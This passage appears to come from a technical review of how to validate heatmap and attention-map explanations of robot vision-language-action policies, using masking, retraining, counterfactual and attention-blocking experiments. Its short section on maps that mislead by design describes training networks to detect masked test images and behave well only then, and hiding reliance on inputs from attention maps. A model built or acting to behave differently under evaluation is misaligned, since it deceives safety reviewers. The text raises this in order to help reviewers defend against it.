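However, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a faithful method can fail this test. If a handwritten digit is the only thing in the image, both a trained and an untrained network may respond to it, and a faithful method would mark the digit for both. They therefore built tasks in which they knew what the map should show. In one, each image combined photos from two groups of objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first group, here the espresso. Guided backpropagation now passed, marking only the espresso for the trained network and both photos for an untrained one. For a robot, this suggests running the test on a crowded table with an instruction that names one object,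 since almost any map would highlight a lone carton.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test also errs in the other direction, by giving excellent scores to pure noise. Two random maps have nothing in common, so a method that outputs noise appears highly sensitive to the weights. A faithful map has to stay partly the same when the upper layers are scrambled. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of empty lake, no change to the layers above can make the patch matter, so it should stay dark throughout the test. Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by occlusion, and guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the reverse of its ranking in the scrambling test.

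*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, treats sensitivity to the model's weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

Passing is therefore weak evidence for a heatmap, while failing is stronger evidence against it, provided that the scene contains several objects and the scrambling changed what the network does. The check also takes little compute, because it needs no new training and only one more heatmap for each stage.

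### Hiding and revealing the top-ranked inputs

Masking and insertion tests examine how a heatmap ranks the inputs. In a masking test, usually called deletion in the literature, a program hides the pixels in order from highest score to lowest and records the output at each step. In an insertion test, it starts from a blank image and reveals the pixels in the same order. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the usual score for classifiers, the area under the resulting curve. A good heatmap gives a low area for masking, because the output should collapse early, and a high area for insertion.

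A robot's output is a movement, so there is no probability to watch collapse. A natural substitute is the distance between the original action $a(x)$ and the action after the program has hidden the top $k$ inputs:

$$D(k) = \lVert a(x) - a(x^{(k)}) \rVert$$

If the map is good, this distance rises early. As with occlusion, a policy that works by denoising must start from the same noise every time.

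Engineers should run both the masking and insertion tests, because masking shows which inputs the network needs, given everything else in the scene, while insertion shows which inputs are sufficient. Suppose a car's camera and lidar can each trigger full braking, and a heatmap ranks the camera first. Hiding the camera leaves the brake command at 1, and hiding the lidar as well brings it to 0. This masking curve of 1, 1, 0 makes the camera look irrelevant. The insertion test starts with both sensors hidden and restores the camera first, giving a curve of 0, 1, 1, which shows that the camera alone can trigger full braking.

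Neither test shows how the network classified an object. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) notes that they don't measure whether an explanation distinguishes one class from a similar one. Hiding the soup carton will change the arm's movement whether the network classified it as soup or milk. An engineer could get closer to an answer by keeping the image the same, changing the object named in the instruction, and checking whether the carton's influence changes.

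According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the results also depend on the size of the hidden patches, what replaces them, and which output the tester measures. This makes small leads hard to interpret. *Saliency-R1* (2026), for example, tested heatmaps of a model that describes images, using 1,000 images from each of three datasets. On one dataset, its masking score was 5.46% better than the runner-up's with 5% of the pixels hidden, and 2.57% better with 30% hidden. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that tests of this family often rank the same methods in different orders.

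### Are masked images a fair test?

Masking tests share a weakness with occlusion: the action may change only because the damaged image is unlike anything in the training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how serious this is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary photos. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant color, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new network on photos damaged in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. The damaged photos still contained most of the information needed for the task, so most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the images being unlike those it was trained on.

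ROAR (remove and retrain) tests a heatmap method by hiding the top-ranked pixels in all the training and test images, training a new network from scratch, and measuring how much accuracy it loses. It was checked on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information, using a deliberately wrong ranking that put those four last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the wrong ranking look good, but with retraining it held until 75% of the inputs were gone and only the informative ones remained. On real photos, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine the maps of many noisy copies of an image did much better.

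But the retrained network may learn to use cues that the original ignored, so ROAR measures what information is left in the images more directly than it measures what the original relied on. An accident investigator needs to know what the policy running at the time relied on. Retraining a seven-billion-weight policy for each heatmap method and each amount of masking would also take a lot of computation.

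*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that blurring finished heatmaps improved their ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add any information about the network. The likely reason is that blurring makes the removed pixels clump together. On a dataset of bird photos, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% when the same total area was removed as one random rectangle. Scattered missing pixels are easy to fill in from their neighbors, whereas a rectangle can cover the whole bird. A method can therefore improve its ROAR score by producing heatmaps with larger blobs.

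Other replies try to make the missing part look less strange. Binder and colleagues filled hidden regions from a blurred copy of the same photo. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that transformers allow a more natural kind of removal that avoids the bias introduced by blacked-out pixels. A transformer takes a list of tokens, so a program can leave out those for the hidden patches. This could suit VLA models, though a policy that has always received 256 image patches may also react oddly to 200.

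For a robot, the most useful precaution is probably to hide other regions of the image as a control. If hiding the soup carton moves the planned hand position by six centimeters, the engineer should also hide several regions with the same shape and area as the carton. The figures from Song and colleagues show that matching the area alone is not enough. If hiding those regions moves the planned position by only one centimeter, the strangeness of a partly hidden image is a poor explanation for the other five.

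### Changing the scene

A counterfactual test changes something in the scene, such as an object's position, so it doesn't leave artificial holes in the picture. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) applied such tests to agents that had learned to play Atari games by trial and error. As with a robot, each action these agents take affects what they see next.

They first surveyed how other researchers used heatmaps. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps as evidence about an agent's behavior, making 46 separate claims. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behavior. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

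Atrey and colleagues recommend writing such claims in a fixed form: a certain object is bright on the map, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behavior. They tested three claims of this form with Toybox, a version of the Atari games that let them edit the game state itself, and computed three kinds of heatmap for each claim.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A gap through the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the bricks at the back, and people often claim that agents learn to aim for it. The heatmaps were bright around the tunnel. If the tunnel were the reason, the brightness should have followed it when the researchers moved the wall sideways. Instead, the brightness weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the wall did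 not restore the pattern. The agent may respond to tunnels only in certain places, or the heatmaps may be unreliable, but in either case the bright spot doesn't establish that agents aim for tunnels in general.

The next claim came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure. Perhaps the agent used the score to tell where it was in a familiar sequence of moves. The researchers froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers, and averaged 50 runs of 1,000 steps for each change. The changes reduced the agent's rewards to different degrees, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score changed over time almost as it did in normal play. The map correctly highlighted the score as something that affected the game, but it gave almost no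 indication of how the score mattered or which changes would do harm.

The last claim, based on watching the maps during play, was that enemies light up when they come close because the agent has learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 recorded frames, the correlations between an enemy's brightness and its distance were weak, positive for some enemies and negative for others. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther away, they detected no effect for any of the five.

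These results come from small networks playing two games, so they don't give an error rate for heatmaps on robots, but they do show how easily people read a strategy into a bright patch. The conclusion that such maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but poor for confirming them seems right for robots too.

Engineers can make this kind of change by hand on a real table. Suppose the soup is on the left and the milk is on the right, and the arm takes the soup when told to take the milk. A heatmap that shows the left carton in red could mean that the network is responding to the soup's appearance or that it has learned to reach left. If the engineer swaps the cartons and the arm goes right, it is following the soup. If it goes left again and picks up the milk, location better explains the original mistake. A supervisor who saw only the second attempt would have counted it as a success.

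Changing the scene can still alter more than the tester intends. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention. For example, taking the soup away may expose a can behind it and remove a shadow that helped the network locate the table. Swapping the cartons changes less of the scene than removing one does.

### Single steps and whole rollouts

Masking tests usually stop after one output, and so did the image-shifting experiment that Bojarski and colleagues ran on PilotNet. That experiment showed what affected the steering command, but not whether the car would have left its lane.

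An effect on one step may grow or disappear over a rollout. If hiding a carton shifts the hand one millimeter to the left at every step, the hand is five centimeters off after 50 steps and the gripper misses the object. If the policy uses the next image to correct each shift, the outcome doesn't change. A large effect can also be harmless, as when the arm passes a cup on the other side and still picks up the milk.

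A mistake may also start well before the moment the heatmap describes. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that researchers can't simply apply definitions of counterfactual explanations from single-prediction models to reinforcement learning, because an agent acts in sequence and has goals and plans. For example, by step 60 the robot's hand may be right beside the soup, and its joint positions alone may keep it going. Changing the camera image then would have little effect, even if a misread image at step 5 sent the arm there.

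A whole-rollout test therefore hides the carton in every frame from every camera throughout the attempt. The engineer keeps the starting positions the same and runs a matching set of attempts with a control region hidden, then compares the success rates and notes which object the arm picked up. This takes many attempts, because a drop from 15 successes in 20 to 12 in 20 could easily be chance.

The single-step test is still needed alongside the whole-rollout test, because the two robots receive different inputs after the first altered movement. Their later actions differ partly because of the mask and partly because their hands are in different positions. Only a test on the recorded inputs from a single moment isolates what influenced the action at that moment.

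### What the mathematics rules out

Heatmap methods need testing even when they come with popular mathematical guarantees. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) proves that two of these guarantees don't help with the questions engineers usually have. One is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value. The other is linearity, which means that if the output is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own term. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding an input over many combinations of the others.

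The theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and wants to know how the model responds when one input changes within some range. It needs three assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its current value.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question, as a black image usually does.
- The possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way inside the range and consist of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

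Let sensitivity be the worst-case chance of detecting a behavior in models that have it, and specificity the worst-case chance of correctly ruling it out in models that don't. Then for any rule that uses only the scores,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin toss that ignores the model achieves a sum of exactly 1.

An example with one obstacle sensor shows why. Suppose the sensor's reading $x$ is 1 and the baseline is 0. Car A brakes with strength $0.5x$. Car B brakes with strength $x$ up to a reading of 0.75, and with $1.5 - x$ above that. Both cars output 0.5 now and 0 at the baseline, so any method that satisfies completeness must give the reading a score of 0.5 in both. But if the reading rises to 1.1, car A's braking increases to 0.55 while car B's falls to 0.4. The general proof likewise keeps a model's behavior near the current input fixed and changes its behavior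 farther away to give the score any chosen value.

The theorem describes the worst case over all models in the class, and training might produce only well-behaved ones. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether the scores revealed which direction an input pushes the output, and whether the output is sensitive to that input at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was near chance on images. The image experiments tested scores for single pixels, which are harder and less useful to ask about than a whole carton, although the theorem also extends to groups of inputs.

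The theorem doesn't apply in some cases. Most methods describe a linear model correctly, and the plain gradient is enough for questions about small enough changes. Anyone who can run the model can also test the changes they care about directly. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to a group of ten pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if the model's output can't change faster than a known rate. At OpenVLA's six actions a second, that many runs would take nearly an hour. Testing one specific change, such as hiding the carton, takes only two runs, but the result applies only to that change.

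In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) start with all the models that the user considers possible and keep those that give the observed output. An explanation is informative if it narrows down how the remaining models could behave on other inputs. They prove that a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Adding a finite number of further explanations doesn't change this. A gradient can still be accurate for tiny changes to the input, but another situation that the robot meets will usually differ by more than that.

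Gradients become informative when the user knows that the model's slopes and curvature are limited. For one input, if the curvature is never more than $C$, then a change of size $d$ satisfies

$$|F(x+d) - F(x) - F'(x)\,d| \le \tfrac{1}{2}Cd^2$$

With a gradient of zero and $C = 0.2$, changing the reading by 1 can change the brake command by at most 0.1. Without a limit like $C$, a reading with a zero gradient can still have a large effect on the command, as with the car that is already braking fully for a cyclist. Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave images to later work, but they suggest supplying each heatmap with evidence of how smoothly the policy behaves around that input.

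### Maps that mislead by design

The errors so far have been accidental, but Günther and colleagues also cite studies in which people manipulated explanations on purpose, and one that describes how to develop models whose explanations always look harmless. Masking tests can be exploited this way because masked images look unnatural. A developer could train a network to recognize them and respond as a well-behaved network would, while acting differently on ordinary images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* mentions another method, which is to alter an image's heatmap by making changes to the image that are too small for people to see. A company that wants its robot to pass a safety review has a motive to try these methods, so reviewers should choose some of the tests themselves and use real objects, which a network can't so easily recognize as a test.

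### What a passed test supports

For the arm that took the soup, each test supports a different statement:

| Passed test | What an engineer can say | What may still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled weights | The heatmap depends on what the network learned | The carton influenced this movement |
| Masking, with controls | Hiding the carton at this moment would have changed the movement | The network mistook soup for milk |
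| Insertion | The marked region is enough to produce nearly the same movement | The network needed that region |
| Swapped cartons | In this scene, the arm follows the soup and not the location | It would do so on another table |
| Whole rollout, with controls | Seeing the carton affects which object the arm ends up holding | This was the moment that decided it |

An incident report could state the masking result this way: "Hiding the soup carton in this frame moved the planned hand position by six centimeters; hiding five other regions of the same shape moved it by one centimeter at most." Another engineer with the recorded inputs could repeat that measurement, whereas a statement like "The robot was looking at the soup" doesn't describe a measurement they could repeat.

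## Attention maps in robot models

An attention map colors each image patch by how much weight the action tokens gave it. People who say that a robot "was looking at the soup" are often basing this on such a map. The network already computes these weights to produce a movement, so a program only has to save them, without hiding or moving anything.

In each attention layer, the network turns every token into three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The score of token $i$ for token $j$ is the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key, divided by the square root of the lists' length $d$. For all tokens at once:

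$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The softmax turns the scores into a table of weights in which each action token has a row. The row's weights for the image patches, arranged by the patches' positions in the photo, form an attention map.

### From thousands of weights to one picture

A layer computes several such tables in parallel, one for each of its "heads", and a policy that works by denoising repeats the calculation at every step. Evo-1, the small VLA model in the experiments of *GRAF-VLA*, plans 50 actions in 32 denoising steps, and its action decoder has eight attention blocks. Each head therefore produces 50 × 8 × 32 = 12,800 rows of weights for one decision. The usual way to get a single picture is to average over the $K$ action tokens, $H$ heads, $L$ layers and $T$ denoising steps:

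$$\bar{A}_j = \frac{1}{T L H K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_{ij}^{(t,l,h)}$$

An averaged attention map may not match any of the maps that went into it. If one head gives the soup a weight of 0.9 and the milk 0.1, and another head does the reverse, the averaged map shows both cartons at 0.5. Strong attention to the gripper in only the last two denoising steps would barely show after being averaged with the other 30.

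The location of the attention weights also varies by model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) contrasts two designs. In π0.5, the action expert shares its attention layers with the image-and-text model, while NVIDIA's GR00T has separate layers for drawing on images and words. In the shared design, the weight is divided among image patches, words and other action tokens. A rescaled map looks just as vivid whether the patches together get 0.2 of the total or 0.9.

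### Why a large weight can have little influence

An attention map shows the weights but not the values they multiply. For example, an action token might have weights of 0.67 for a soup patch, 0.24 for a milk patch and 0.09 for the word "milk". If we simplify the values to single numbers, say 0.1, 2 and 1, the contributions are 0.07, 0.48 and 0.09. The soup patch is the brightest spot on the map, but most of what the action token receives comes from the milk patch.

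After tokens have exchanged information through several layers, a token's position doesn't reliably indicate what information it holds, but an attention map still colors the image patch where the token started.

Finally, an attention map leaves out a transformer's feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers and transform each token separately. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, tracked how three models that answer questions about images came to favor the correct answer over its competitors. At the layer where the image information had its greatest effect, the feed-forward layers accounted for 48 to 82% of the gain, depending on the model.

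### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language model researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's output before VLA models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the output. They tested both predictions on text models that read a passage word by word in both directions and then apply a single attention layer.

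Attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, the averages for different tasks ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. In a simpler model that processed each word on its own, they ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. This difference fits the idea that mixing weakens the agreement, since a word's position is a better guide to its content when the words haven't exchanged information. Agreement may therefore also be weak in VLA models, whose tokens exchange information in every layer.

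Jain and Wallace then replaced the attention weights. For one negative movie review, the original map highlighted the word "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" and left the model's output at 0.01, close to the most negative rating. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted that attention weights agree only weakly with gradients, but objected to replacing the weights. The network learns the parts that compute its weights together with everything else, so weights inserted by hand, separately for each review, don't belong to any trained model. They also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

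Wiegreffe and Pinter's own tests gave more mixed results than either title suggests. On two news datasets, a model with equal weights for all words did almost as well as one with learned attention, so a map of the learned weights could hardly explain the model's success. On medical records of possible diabetes, the learned weights were clearly useful. A simpler network that processed each word separately scored 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 when given those weights, compared with 0.70 when it learned its own and 0.40 with equal ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained full models to give answers similar to the original model's, but with attention weights as different as possible. With weights from such a model, the simpler network scored only 0.50 on the diabetes records, but on records of anemia it did as well as with the original weights.

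*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reviews this debate and asks in its title why attention should be used for explanation when gradient maps and similar methods exist. It also describes a way to train models to give little attention to forbidden words while still relying on them. A developer could try the same method to hide a robot's reliance on certain inputs from its attention map.

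For models that process images, masking tests support a middle position. When Mann and colleagues hid the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8 percentage points in one model and by 11 in PaliGemma, the model on which Physical Intelligence built π0.5. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), hiding the regions with the most attention cut accuracy by 47.3 points, while a control that hid the same number of random regions cut it by 6.1. The paper's model has a component designed to locate evidence in the image, so the result may not apply to ordinary attention layers.

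However, *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that such models often attend to the relevant evidence and then fail to use it. Over 3,090 examples, Mann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.001 between how concentrated a map was and whether the answer was correct. A classifier using the attention in all 32 layers of one model predicted errors somewhat better than chance, so the attention weights contain some information about reliability. But that information is spread over many layers in a pattern that a person looking at a colored photo wouldn't see.

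### Attention pictures in current robot research

Some robot papers still treat attention maps as sufficient evidence of what a model bases its decisions on. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that uses recordings of failed attempts to improve a VLA model, and supports the method's benefits with success rates on several benchmarks. To show what the policy has learned, the paper overlays the attention weights between action tokens and image patches on camera images. The bright spots fall on grippers, handles and bowls. From these maps, without a masking test, the paper concludes that the model bases its decisions on the relevant contact regions, that it has "high interpretability", and that this explains why it generalizes well.

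The pictures only weakly support these conclusions. They color only the top 3 to 10% of the attention, so the areas that receive the other 90% or more look as if the model ignored them. The maps also look good whether or not the policy is reliable. The paper describes attention as peaking precisely at the contact points for both pressing a stapler and turning a switch. In the simulator's standard setting, the policy pressed the stapler in every attempt but turned the switch in only 66%.

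The opposite combination occurs too. Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, worked with a network that drives a simulated car from three cameras. They report that even when it drove perfectly, people couldn't make sense of its maps. They therefore added a penalty during training for every difference between the average attention $\bar{A}$ in the last layer and a mask $M$ that marks vehicles, pedestrians, signs, lane markings and road edges:

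$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} = \sum_j M_j \log\frac{M_j}{\bar{A}_j}$$

After retraining, the maps neatly outlined these objects. In one scene, both versions of the network braked for a pedestrian, but only the retrained version produced a map that a person could read.

The penalty also improved the driving. With 14 hours of training data, the share of routes completed in an unfamiliar town rose from 41% to 79%. With 55 hours, in another test town, it rose only from 70% to 73%, though the car broke fewer rules. The improvement suggests that the penalty changed what the network relied on and not just how its maps looked. But a map that matches the mask is weak evidence about any particular decision, because the developers trained the network to produce matching maps. If the network braked for a reflection on the road, its map might still highlight a pedestrian.

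### Blocking attention to images or words

A more direct way to learn what attention contributes is to cut it off. In Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, this takes one extra term in the formula:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is 0 where token $i$ can attend to token $j$ and minus infinity where it can't. A blocked token gets a weight of zero, and the other weights grow in proportion so that they still sum to 1. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, blocking the soup patch raises the weight on the milk patch from 0.24 to 0.73 and the weight on the word "milk" from 0.09 to 0.27.

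Besides blocking attention, Shi and colleagues measured how well the attention maps of π0.5 and OpenVLA match the simulator's outlines of the robot and the objects in the task. They did this only on LIBERO-10, a suite of ten long tasks, most of which have two parts, such as turning on a stove and then putting a pot on it.

| LIBERO-10, full rollouts | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of image attention on robot or objects | 0.63 | 0.59 |
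| Brightest patch lies on robot or objects | 63% | 96% |
| Overlap of brightest tenth with robot and objects | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Overlap of brightest tenth with objects alone | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The overlap is the number of patches that belong to both areas divided by the number that belong to at least one. Low values partly result from this definition. If the robot and objects cover 60 of 256 patches, and 16 of the 26 brightest lie among them, the overlap is 16/70, or 0.23. The shares in the top row also depend on the size of the region. A uniform map would put half its weight on a region that fills half the image.

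The attention also moved during the task, from the stove to the pot in the example above. A supervisor would find such a map convincing, and the brightest patch in OpenVLA's map is almost always in a sensible place.

The blocking experiment cut the action tokens off from the images, or from the text, in every layer. Each figure below is the success rate over 200 rollouts.

| Success rate, % | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
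|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, unmodified | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5, images blocked | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5, text blocked | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| OpenVLA, unmodified | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA, images blocked | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| OpenVLA, text blocked | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Another experiment suggests that OpenVLA still relies on images but can use them indirectly. When Shi and colleagues blocked its access to the images while it was processing the prompt, success fell to zero in all four suites. In OpenVLA, the text tokens come after the image patches and can draw on them, so the action tokens can get visual information from the text tokens. A map of attention from actions to patches leaves out this indirect route.

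The collapse with blocked text is also ambiguous. OpenVLA's text includes a fixed question around the instruction, and the experiment blocked both together, so the policy may have failed because the familiar wording was missing. In π0.5, the researchers blocked the parts separately. Blocking only the instruction's words lowered the average success rate by 1.3 points, a sign that instructions only weakly control the policy, though *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* finds that sensitivity to changes in wording varies between models. Blocking only two formatting tokens, a start marker and a line break, lowered the success rate on LIBERO-10 by 36 points, so the network evidently uses these tokens even though they mean nothing to a reader.

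Blocking attention can itself disrupt a model, as blacking out pixels can. When Shi and colleagues stopped images and text in π0.5 from exchanging information, success on LIBERO-10 fell from 93.5% to zero. When they also stopped the action tokens from drawing on the text, success rose to 71.5%. The isolated text tokens probably held unusual activations that disrupted the action expert. Shi and colleagues caution that failures under blocking are not the same as failures in ordinary use.

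It is unclear whether the model with the sharper attention map depends more on what the map marks. OpenVLA's map has the more reliable peak, while π0.5's performance drops more when it loses direct access to the images. But Shi and colleagues measured the maps only on LIBERO-10, where both models fail almost completely without the images, with success rates of 0% and 1%. Losing the images affects the two models very differently only in the Goal, Spatial and Object suites.

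Covering parts of the camera image tests more directly whether the models need the regions that the maps mark. On LIBERO-10, painting the robot black in the image cut success from 54% to 1% for OpenVLA and from 75% to 30% for π0.5, which suggests that OpenVLA, the model with the sharper peak, depended more on seeing the robot. Replacing the target object with the background color cut success to 5% for OpenVLA and 0% for π0.5, which weakly suggests that π0.5 depended more on seeing the object. Sharpness is therefore a poor way to compare how much two models depend on a region.

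Averaging attention maps over all layers adds to the problem because it gives the most sensitive layer no more weight than the rest. In π0.5, blocking the images only around that layer reduced success on LIBERO-10 to 4%.

### Weighting attention by gradients

*GRAF-VLA* (November 2026) tries to repair attention maps by combining each attention weight with its gradient. The method suits policies that produce movements by denoising.

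1. Reduce the decision to one number. The program adds up the squared outputs of the action decoder over all the denoising steps, $\phi = \sum_t \lVert f_t \rVert^2$, and computes the gradient of $\phi$ for every attention weight in a single backward pass.
2. Multiply each attention weight by its gradient and set negative products to zero. If a soup patch has a weight of 0.6 and a gradient of 0.1, it scores 0.06. A gripper patch with a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.10 and overtakes it.
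3. Combine the heads and layers. Instead of a plain average, heads and layers count for more if the gradients mark them as important, and later layers get a bonus.
4. Trace the context. In the image-and-text model, every token starts with credit only for itself, and each layer passes credit between tokens according to the scores from the earlier steps. This is meant to account for the mixing that plain maps ignore.
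5. Trace the action decoder. The program scores how the action tokens drew on the context, separately at each denoising step, and then averages the steps.
6. Put the scores from the context, $r_A$, and from the decoder, $r_B$, on the same scale by subtracting their means $\mu$ and dividing by their standard deviations $\sigma$, and then add them:

$$r = 0.9\,\frac{r_A - \mu_A}{\sigma_A} + 0.1\,\frac{r_B - \mu_B}{\sigma_B}$$

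7. Score the robot's state separately. The eight numbers that describe it enter after the image-and-text model, so the program uses gradient times input for them and multiplies the result by the attention that the decoder paid to the state as a whole.

Some of these choices limit what the map means. Because $\phi$ measures the size of the output, the gradient favors inputs that would strengthen the current movement. If the arm is moving straight ahead, an input that would only add a slight push to the left gets almost no credit. Because of the 0.9 in the formula, the final picture comes mostly from the image-and-text model, although the gradients there still start from the action.

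The program also rescales the scores for image patches and for words separately, so that each set adds up to one. The map would therefore highlight a word even if the policy ignored its instruction, and readers cannot compare a word's brightness with a carton's.

### Which map finds the patches that matter

The researchers ran masking and insertion tests on the maps over whole rollouts, choosing the patches again for each camera image. They compared GRAF-VLA with random patches and with plain attention averaged over either the shallower layers or all layers. The tests covered the four LIBERO suites and Meta-World, a simulated benchmark of 50 manipulation tasks, with ten rollouts per task. A good map gives low success rates in the "hide" rows and high ones in the "show" rows.

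| Success rate, % | Random patches | Attention, shallow layers | Attention, all layers | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, hide 10% | 65.8 | 35.4 | 43.6 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, hide 30% | 49.2 | 17.0 | 30.6 | 6.6 |
| Meta-World, show 30% | 12.6 | 22.8 | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Meta-World, show 50% | 29.6 | 41.4 | 24.8 | 56.6 |
| LIBERO, hide 10% | 84.5 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO, hide 30% | 80.5 | 1.2 | 12.8 | 5.2 |
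| LIBERO, show 30% | 4.8 | 56.0 | 17.0 | 37.0 |
| LIBERO, show 70% | 80.0 | 80.8 | 78.2 | 86.0 |

Plain attention does much better here than its critics might expect, but the choice of layers matters a great deal. On LIBERO, hiding the 30% of patches ranked highest by the shallow layers almost always made the robot fail, while hiding a random 30% had little effect. When only the top 30% were left visible, the robot succeeded 56% of the time if attention was averaged over the shallow layers and 17% if it was averaged over all layers. On Meta-World, showing the patches picked by the all-layer average worked even worse than showing random ones, so averaging over all layers to avoid an arbitrary choice may produce the worst map.

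GRAF-VLA clearly performs best on Meta-World. On LIBERO, shallow-layer attention does better when the program hides or shows only a small part of the image, and GRAF-VLA matches or beats it with larger parts. The paper suggests that LIBERO's two cameras may let the policy make up for patches missing from one view, so that the exact ranking of patches matters less. This could explain smaller differences between the methods, but not why shallow-layer attention does better with small parts.

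Plain attention does much worse than GRAF-VLA over whole rollouts but slightly better in tests on single decisions. In these tests, the program left the rollout alone and measured how far the planned actions changed when it altered the image. On Meta-World, hiding patches according to plain attention changed the plan more than hiding them according to GRAF-VLA at every level, for example by 19.0 compared with 18.1 when the program hid 40% of the patches. Plain attention also did better at insertion, except when only 20% of the patches were visible.

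Part of the reason may be that a big change in the plan doesn't always harm the task. The decoder plans 50 actions, but on Meta-World the robot carries out only the first 15 before it looks again, so a change late in the plan can increase the distance without affecting the task. Tuning may also play a part. The researchers chose GRAF-VLA's settings by searching for those that did best in whole-rollout masking and insertion tests, using other random seeds, while plain attention kept its published settings. This gives GRAF-VLA an advantage in the test it wins. The rollouts are still the more relevant test for an engineer who wants to know what makes a robot fail, but a fair comparison would tune both methods.

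### Bright corners

Some of GRAF-VLA's maps highlight corners of the image that are irrelevant to the task. When the robot had to put a bowl on a plate, the maps highlighted the bottom-right corner of both camera images, very faintly at first and then brightly once the gripper got close to the objects. They highlighted no corners in a simple Meta-World scene with one puck and one hole.

*GRAF-VLA* attributes the highlighted corners to a known behavior of vision transformers, which store information about the whole image in a few patches that contain little detail. An empty corner looks much like its neighbors, so the network loses little by overwriting it. If the policy later uses this stored information, the corner token does influence the movement, which is why the paper calls the highlight correct. The formatting tokens that π0.5 needed may play a similar role.

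The paper's supplement adds that the pixels in the corner don't matter for the action and hiding them should have little effect. These statements are compatible only because "this patch matters" can refer to either the token inside the network or that part of the scene. A supervisor who sees a bright corner will look for something in that corner of the room, so the highlight will mislead them.

Hiding corner patches may also lower GRAF-VLA's scores. When the program hides 10% of the patches, or about 26 per camera, each one in a corner leaves one fewer for the gripper or the bowl. This might contribute to GRAF-VLA's weaker results for small masks on LIBERO, where the corners appeared.

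The paper acknowledges that it does not test its explanation directly. Two experiments would test it. Covering the corner of the camera image should leave the robot's behavior almost unchanged, since the network can store the same information in another patch. Preventing the action tokens from attending to the corner's token, after the vision encoder has stored information in it, should disrupt the movement. If neither had any effect, the bright corner would be a mistake in the map.

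## Information the model holds and information that moves the robot

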